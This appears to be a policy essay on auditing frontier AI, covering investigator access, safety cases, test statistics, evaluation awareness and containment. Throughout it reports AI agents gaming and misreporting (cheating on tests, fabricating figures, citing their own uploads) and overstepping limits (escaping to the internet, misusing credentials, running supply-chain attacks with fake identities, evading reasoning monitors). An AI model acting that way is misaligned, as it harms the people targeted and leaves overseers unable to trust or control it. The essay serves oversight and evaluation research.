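METR's investigation shows how much access a fairly willing company gave. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and read transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went. The investigators couldn't query the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to its own researchers too. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they requested data from its staff, who supplied about 285 transcripts at first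 and over a thousand more on the third visit.

That was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR says these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and might have lied without anyone noticing. The message records may also be unreliable, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to alter them. METR thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

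OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public one. METR could still tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this had affected its judgement about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its findings.

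A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked that outside investigators get the same access and editorial independence as air-accident investigators. That standard is fair for a public inquiry but harsh for a company that invited outsiders in while its own investigation was still running. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work.

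### How much access do the rules give?

The EU Code requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. This might suit a minor update.
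- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it. This might suit a very large jump in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

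The paper matches these levels to three standards in the Code, which it describes as "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The matching is the researchers' own and implies that a company could defend black-box access as current best practice. Time also matters, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

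Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), a policy paper written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that black-box tests can no longer support claims about loss of control. Its best evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview. Signals inside the model suggested that it suspected a test in 6.5 per cent of cases, but its written reasoning showed this in only 0.8 per cent, so an evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

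Apollo wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. If a company can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. More generally, it wants them to have the same access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This would partly extend an existing provision, since the Code already lists activations among what in-house evaluators should have where appropriate. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but that doesn't make the Mythos figures less reliable.

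In a July post, Apollo Research argued that testing the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developer. Outsiders would also need to examine earlier versions of the model, its recorded attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This is sensible because deception might be visible halfway through training and hidden by the end. No American law in force gives an auditor an explicit right to these records.

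The FRONTIER Act might give assessors access to a model's activations. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the largest developers would have to give assessors "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. The bill doesn't mention activations or training records. But to get a licence, an assessor would have to submit its proposed methods to the Under Secretary for AI Security. Once approved, an assessor whose methods involved studying activations could argue that it reasonably needed them. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete, which could eventually happen to an assessor that relied on black-box tests.

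The bill would also weaken the company's control over publication. METR had nobody to appeal to about redactions. Under the bill, if federal or state officials thought a redaction in an assessor's report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether it was justified.

### Secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators could use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design. Someone who has tested a safety filter knows how to get past it, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release.

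Most answers to objections about auditor access come from other industries that let inspectors see confidential information. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts with only the access they need, log their activity, and have them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Evaluators can run white-box tests through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of the weights. Standard terms and a single point of contact would save staff time.

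These measures deal better with leaks than with what evaluators remember, for which companies mainly have to rely on confidentiality agreements. Some of the more ambitious technical solutions also aren't ready. For example, secure enclaves, which let someone run tests on data without seeing it, still don't handle very large computations well. But METR's work at OpenAI shows that investigators can have access to material without publishing it. They read far more of the agents' reasoning than they could publish, and readers still learned the main findings.

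### Grades of assurance and internal audit

An auditor who spent a week reading documents and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problems. Accountants distinguish such reports by stating a level of assurance. A full audit gives "reasonable" assurance that the accounts are right, while a quicker review gives only "limited" assurance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Rozenshtein and Brundage describe them as ranging from baseline transparency to verification good enough for a treaty, presumably meaning that governments that distrust each other could rely on it. Brundage, AVERI's director, wants auditors to assess whole organisations instead of one model at a time. That makes sense for loss of control, since a company's network settings, log reviews and internal use may affect every model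 it runs.

A grade would measure only how thorough the audit was. An auditor whose work earned the highest grade might conclude, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards were terrible. Still, grades would make it harder for a company to present a shallow audit as a thorough one. Illinois's audit law has no comparable scale.

Internal auditors can inspect more often than outsiders. They are employees who examine other teams' work and normally report to the board, so that the managers they examine don't control the findings. They could repeat the internet check every week, and they already work under the company's confidentiality rules, which removes most objections about secrets. But because the company pays their salaries, an outside auditor should repeat a sample of their work before relying on it. The outside auditor can then spend more time on the difficult claims about the model.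 The board committees promised in the White House Accord would be a natural place for internal auditors to report.

### Safety cases

An audit starts with a list of claims, and a safety case explains why those claims, taken together, make a system safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years. Signatories of the EU Code already send the AI Office a report that resembles a safety case before marketing a model.

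A company that wants to use a new agent internally could argue that the agent lacks the skill to escape its environment, that monitors would catch an attempt in time, or that the agent won't try. The third argument is the hardest to verify, so the company would do better to rely on the first two. As agents become more skilled, the first argument weakens and the case depends more on containment and monitoring. Those are easier to inspect, but the auditor still has to judge whether they would work against such a skilled agent.

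A safety case lets an auditor test each step of an argument separately and see which assumptions the whole argument depends on. But it can also make a weak conclusion look rigorous. For example, a company might show that its agent failed a simplified hacking exercise and treat this as proof that the agent couldn't attack a real network. The auditor should spend most of the time on steps like this, where the company uses evidence from one situation to support a claim about another.

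Most discussion of safety cases concerns release, but OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy. OpenAI came close to this approach in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But OpenAI itself decided how much evidence was enough. A rule requiring a safety case before each large run could make a developer set that standard in advance, so that an auditor could check whether it had been met and a regulator could question it if it seemed too low.

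Auditors would have less to examine before training ends than they do before a release, because the finished model wouldn't exist yet. They could inspect the training environment and the monitoring, but any claim about the finished model's behavior would be based on smaller or earlier models.

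## Can tests show how a model will behave when it matters?

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, and sometimes that it misbehaves, but they can't yet show that it will behave well when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. The worst behaviour may be too rare to appear in a test, and a model that detects that it is being tested may act differently. Evaluators can also reach very different conclusions from the same results, depending on how they score them.

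### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model tries to escape with probability p each time it runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of no attempts in n runs is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who sees no attempts can't conclude that p is zero, but can rule out large values, because they would probably have produced at least one attempt. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

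(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n test runs without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the model's true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 such runs, the limit is 1 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if none fail, and about 47,000 if one does.

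Even an escape-attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks may be too high, because a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could have 100 attempts a day. Testing alone cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is low enough. Suppose an assessor applying the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk standard required the chance of catastrophe to stay below 1 per cent a year. For agents carrying out a million tasks a day, showing this by the rule of three would take about 110 billion runs without a catastrophe, or 300 years of work at that pace.

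A large developer could afford the smaller target of 30,000 runs, but it would have much more trouble finding 30,000 that are independent and resemble real use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and 1,000 copies of the model working at once would finish them in about three weeks.

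Runs of one model are seldom independent because evaluators usually write a limited number of scenarios and repeat each of them. If an evaluator runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario entirely determines whether the model misbehaves, the 30,000 runs provide only as much information as 300, so the limit is 1 per cent. Usually the scenario only partly determines the outcome. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With m = 100 and r = 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 1 in 900. AISI has published a statistical method, HiBayES, for data with this kind of layered structure.

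Agents can also influence one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages, so their decisions weren't independent. A company that tested its agents one at a time would have learned little about how they would act as a group. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, has admitted to a lack of good approaches for overseeing many agents that work together.

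Simulations of ordinary work come closer to typical use. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through 54,218 simulated tasks, which produced 34 flags at severity level three or higher. In one case the model used a service credential to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to bypass a safeguard. If each flag came from a different task, about 1 task in 1,600 was flagged at this level. At that rate, a test of 300 such tasks would have had an 83 per cent chance of producing no such flags.

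### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters when it changes the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the environment is real. In one of Anthropic's accidental break-ins, the model stopped once it identified the machine as real.

In a 2025 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 2 per cent of test cases at first and in 20.6 per cent after further training. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. A test could therefore become less informative during training, even if the model's behaviour in real use stayed the same.

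How much this weakens the results depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a random 20.6 per cent of 30,000 runs and always behaves well in those, the other 23,820 still count, and the limit rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7,900. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a scenario with an unguarded password and no visible supervisor looks much more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. If the model recognises every scenario in which escape is tempting, the remaining runs provide almost no evidence about whether it would escape.

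The 2026 measurements don't form a trend. The most informative is Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found signs that the model suspected a test far more often in its internal signals than in its written reasoning. Even the higher rate, 6.5 per cent from internal signals, is below 20.6 per cent, but the models, tests and methods were all different. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate.

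Hiding the signs of a test is difficult too. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness as a problem for the company's fixed sets of tests. OpenAI supplements those tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Simulated deployment should help because realistic tasks give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. However, an agent that can identify its operator might still notice something odd.

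### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

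The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

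The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The right way to score cheating depends on the question. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure, but someone worried about loss of control might not, because finding a way round the limits of a test environment is close to the skill that an escape requires. The model gets no credit for that skill under the standard method. METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That approach is reasonable, but the conclusion rests more on judgement than on the test.

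The Decoder reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five cheated, in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 runs out of 475. Even if those runs were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 11.4 per cent may cheat just as often as GPT-5.4. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) criticises AI evaluations for often leaving out this kind of statistical uncertainty.

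METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly obvious. OpenAI also noticed and shared its internal incidents, and together these suggested to METR that the company would catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether training removed the misbehaviour or only the signs of it, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

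Events that summer weakened METR's reassurance. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, the day OpenAI's agents began taking control of an internal software store. OpenAI's monitoring detected something the next day, as METR had expected, but staff let the tests continue.

### What does a rate of 29.2 per cent predict?

In September AISI reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, run before its public release. The tests concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. Astra completed such an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's methods included deceiving developers with fake identities.

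The 29 per cent figure comes from a test in which AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and had built an environment with something to attack, so it doesn't show how often Astra will attack someone in actual use. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the test resembles unsupervised work more than supervised work. When AISI then changed the instructions to limit the task explicitly to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

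AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Nobody knows whether it raised or lowered the rate, since Astra might have attacked because it thought the targets were fake, or held back because it suspected it was being observed.

The comparison with Sol avoids some of these difficulties because AISI ran the models through the same kind of test. But a completed attack requires skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed, and some of the rise to 29.2 per cent may be due to greater skill. Astra is better at hacking than Sol. On the simulated company network that AISI described in December, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol failed every time.

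In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked in the opposite order. Sol scored 48 per cent for violations in the test of whether models keep to their authorised scope, and Astra scored zero. In the simulation of ordinary work, Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34. Socket points out that these results support the conclusion that Astra behaved better in the tested settings, but not that it will respect scope everywhere. Both sets of results can be correct, because Astra might keep to its limits more often in everyday work and still be more dangerous in the situations AISI built. A buyer who saw only one of the two tests would be misled.

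AISI also has some evidence from outside a simulation, obtained by accident. In the incident involving its evaluation of 25 July, it had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. AISI reports that in 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. That average doesn't describe any individual model, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all the actions. The incident shows that agents can take such actions against real targets as well as simulated ones, which makes the September results harder to dismiss.

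Test conditions can also differ from what the evaluators think they are. On the simulated company network, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders. AISI disclosed both facts, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A single success still proves that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, even if those conditions were easier than planned.

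### Can monitors still rely on written reasoning?

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use software to scan this text for signs of bad intentions. The text can reveal why a model did something, which its actions alone often don't, but its value as evidence depends on how accurately it reflects what the model is really doing.

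There was some reason for optimism early in 2026. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study in which OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to alter their written reasoning while solving problems, such as by avoiding certain words. Over more than 13,000 tasks, the models' success rates ranged from 0.1 to about 15.4 per cent. Models that can hardly control their reasoning when asked would probably struggle to disguise it unprompted.

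Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra had more control over what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, and it rates Astra as less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

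OpenAI has shown that Astra can evade the monitors, but not that it does so unprompted. That distinction matters, but it offers limited reassurance. OpenAI's view that Astra is better behaved draws on evaluations of its behaviour, and the model's written reasoning helps evaluators interpret the results. If that reasoning becomes less reliable, a good result is weaker evidence of good behaviour, even if the model's intentions haven't changed. METR has praised OpenAI for not training models against their chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Avoiding this training should slow the loss of evidence, but Astra's results suggest that it doesn't prevent it.

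### The argument that certificates give false confidence

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. He says that models often develop unintended goals in training and do extreme things to achieve them, and that the ability to overpower humanity would give them new ways to pursue those goals. He concludes that nobody should be confident about how a powerful model would behave once it realised that people could no longer constrain it.

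Selsam predicts that developers will create measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's goals match what people intended, and that scores will rise as they do on every other benchmark. He expects developers to set traps too, but he thinks the models will recognise them. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," he writes. He suspects that today's models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour in tests can be trusted. He therefore thinks slower, more careful development would not be enough.

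Selsam's argument implies that audit certificates based on good behaviour in tests would become easier to earn as models improved, but less informative to the public. Politicians and customers would probably trust them more each year because the test results would look better.

Selsam's position is hard to disprove, because bad behaviour in tests confirms it while good behaviour is only weak evidence against it. It may still be right, but it needs evidence that models recognise most tests as tests, and the evidence so far is mixed. Mythos Preview showed signs of suspicion in only a small minority of cases, and Astra attacked simulated targets often enough for AISI to catch it. Behavioural tests evidently still find dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models. Selsam could reply that they will stop doing so after this generation, and no measurement yet rules that out.

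Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, reaches a related conclusion from weaker premises. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A model could learn to do this without having hidden goals, just as pupils who practise old exam papers can do well without understanding the subject.

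A certificate can also mislead careless readers even when the test was conducted honestly. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes how people stretch narrow results into broad claims, such as treating success on olympiad problems as expert-level mathematical reasoning. A headline can easily reduce "No supply-chain attacks in 300 simulated runs, with classifiers on" to "safe". Certificates could at least state the number of runs, the scenarios, the active safeguards and an expiry date.

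### Looking inside the model and watching it in use

White-box methods, which examine a model's internal calculations, are the most direct reply to Selsam. If evaluators can detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they can exclude those cases or test whether the suspicion changes the model's behavior. But a signal for "this looks like a test" is much simpler than a signal for "I would resist control if I could". Evaluators can calibrate the first by showing the model obvious tests and ordinary tasks, but they can't check the second in the same way because they have no confirmed examples of a model with a lasting hidden plan to take control.

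Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which began in November, tries to combine several kinds of evidence. thezvi lists its four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests and adversarial probing don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

This is better than relying on a single score, because a model that behaved well only in tests might still leave traces in its training records or everyday work. But the claims aren't fully independent, since Apollo's confidence about past internal use depends partly on how good OpenAI's monitoring was. Limits on access may weaken the work further. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research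 group Nightingale, says none of OpenAI's outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that standards for this kind of assessment don't yet exist and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Monitoring a model after release avoids the problem of artificial tests because the tasks are real. It also helps evaluators find rare failures. If a model performs a million tasks a day, a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would occur about 100 times on the first day. Evaluators can test a monitor by planting known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many it catches, which is easier than testing a model's intentions. A team at AISI stress-tests the internal monitors of frontier companies.

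But monitoring detects a failure only once it has begun, so it suits small, reversible failures much better than catastrophic ones. It also can't cover copies of a model that other people run on their own computers. OpenAI's response in June showed that a monitor is useful only if somebody acts on its alerts.

### Near misses as test material

AISI concluded from its September simulations that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing models. After an escape that nearly caused harm, evaluators can recreate the situation to test the next model, which is easier than inventing a dangerous situation from scratch. For example, few people would have thought to test whether hundreds of agents might leave one another messages in a software store.

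In September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment and described six incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, a model asked about a California county's earnings used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. In another, an agent that needed a source for its answer uploaded the answer to the internet and cited its own upload. Neither incident would be reportable under SB 53 unless it met the conditions of the deception trigger, but both would make good test scenarios.

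Incident data has two weaknesses as evidence about future behaviour. The first is that six incidents mean little unless we know how many runs they came from. Six in 10,000 runs would be worrying, but six in a billion would be remarkably few, unless the company had missed most of them. A reporting rule could easily fix this by requiring companies to give the number of runs and describe how they searched them. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that incident data covers only failures that models have already shown. AISI warns that a full assessment also requires finding new kinds of failure, and calls this an urgent open question. Developers may also train a new model to avoid the published incidents, and good results on those scenarios would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

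### Rules that don't depend on good behaviour

The remaining reply is to limit what the model can do instead of relying on its intentions. If an agent can't reach the internet, copy its weights or change its own logs, its developer has less need to know whether it would try. Selsam himself accepts that basic precautions could have prevented the summer's attacks, though he thinks they also revealed something about how models form goals that better security won't change.

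David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who led its safety transparency work, wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where no single mechanical failure or human mistake should be enough to cause a disaster. He argues that AI companies have far less redundancy than those industries. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that his examples include a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

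Redundant barriers add a lot of protection if they fail independently. Three barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would then all fail together once in a million. But if a single cause, such as an administrator's stolen password, defeats all three once in 1,000 attempts, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly improve it. A capable agent is also a common cause of failure, because the skills that get it past one barrier may get it past the next. Auditors should therefore spend more time looking for shared weaknesses than counting barriers.

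OpenAI now applies some of this thinking to Astra. It says safeguards for models at its Critical level of hacking ability must address the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users, during development and before release. Campus Technology lists safeguards including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool-use sessions.

Containment depends on whether a model could escape, rather than whether it will try. That is easier to test, because evaluators can order the model to attack a barrier and don't need to guess its motives. But if the model fails to get through, that may mean only that the evaluators used poor methods. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers built suitable software around it.

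Test results also go out of date. Sol never got through AISI's simulated company network, but Astra, released a few months later, got through every time. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could both become less reliable as models improve. A useful rule would require developers to retest their barriers with each substantially stronger model before giving it access to anything sensitive, and would not let them rely on the previous model's result.

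Strict isolation suits training and dangerous tests, where an agent rarely needs the outside world, but most products do need that access. An agent that manages a hospital's appointments, for example, has to read patient records and send messages. Its developer can restrict what it can access and require a person to approve risky actions, but can't cut it off completely. Such uses will still depend partly on the model behaving well, and regulators will have to decide how much access the available evidence justifies.
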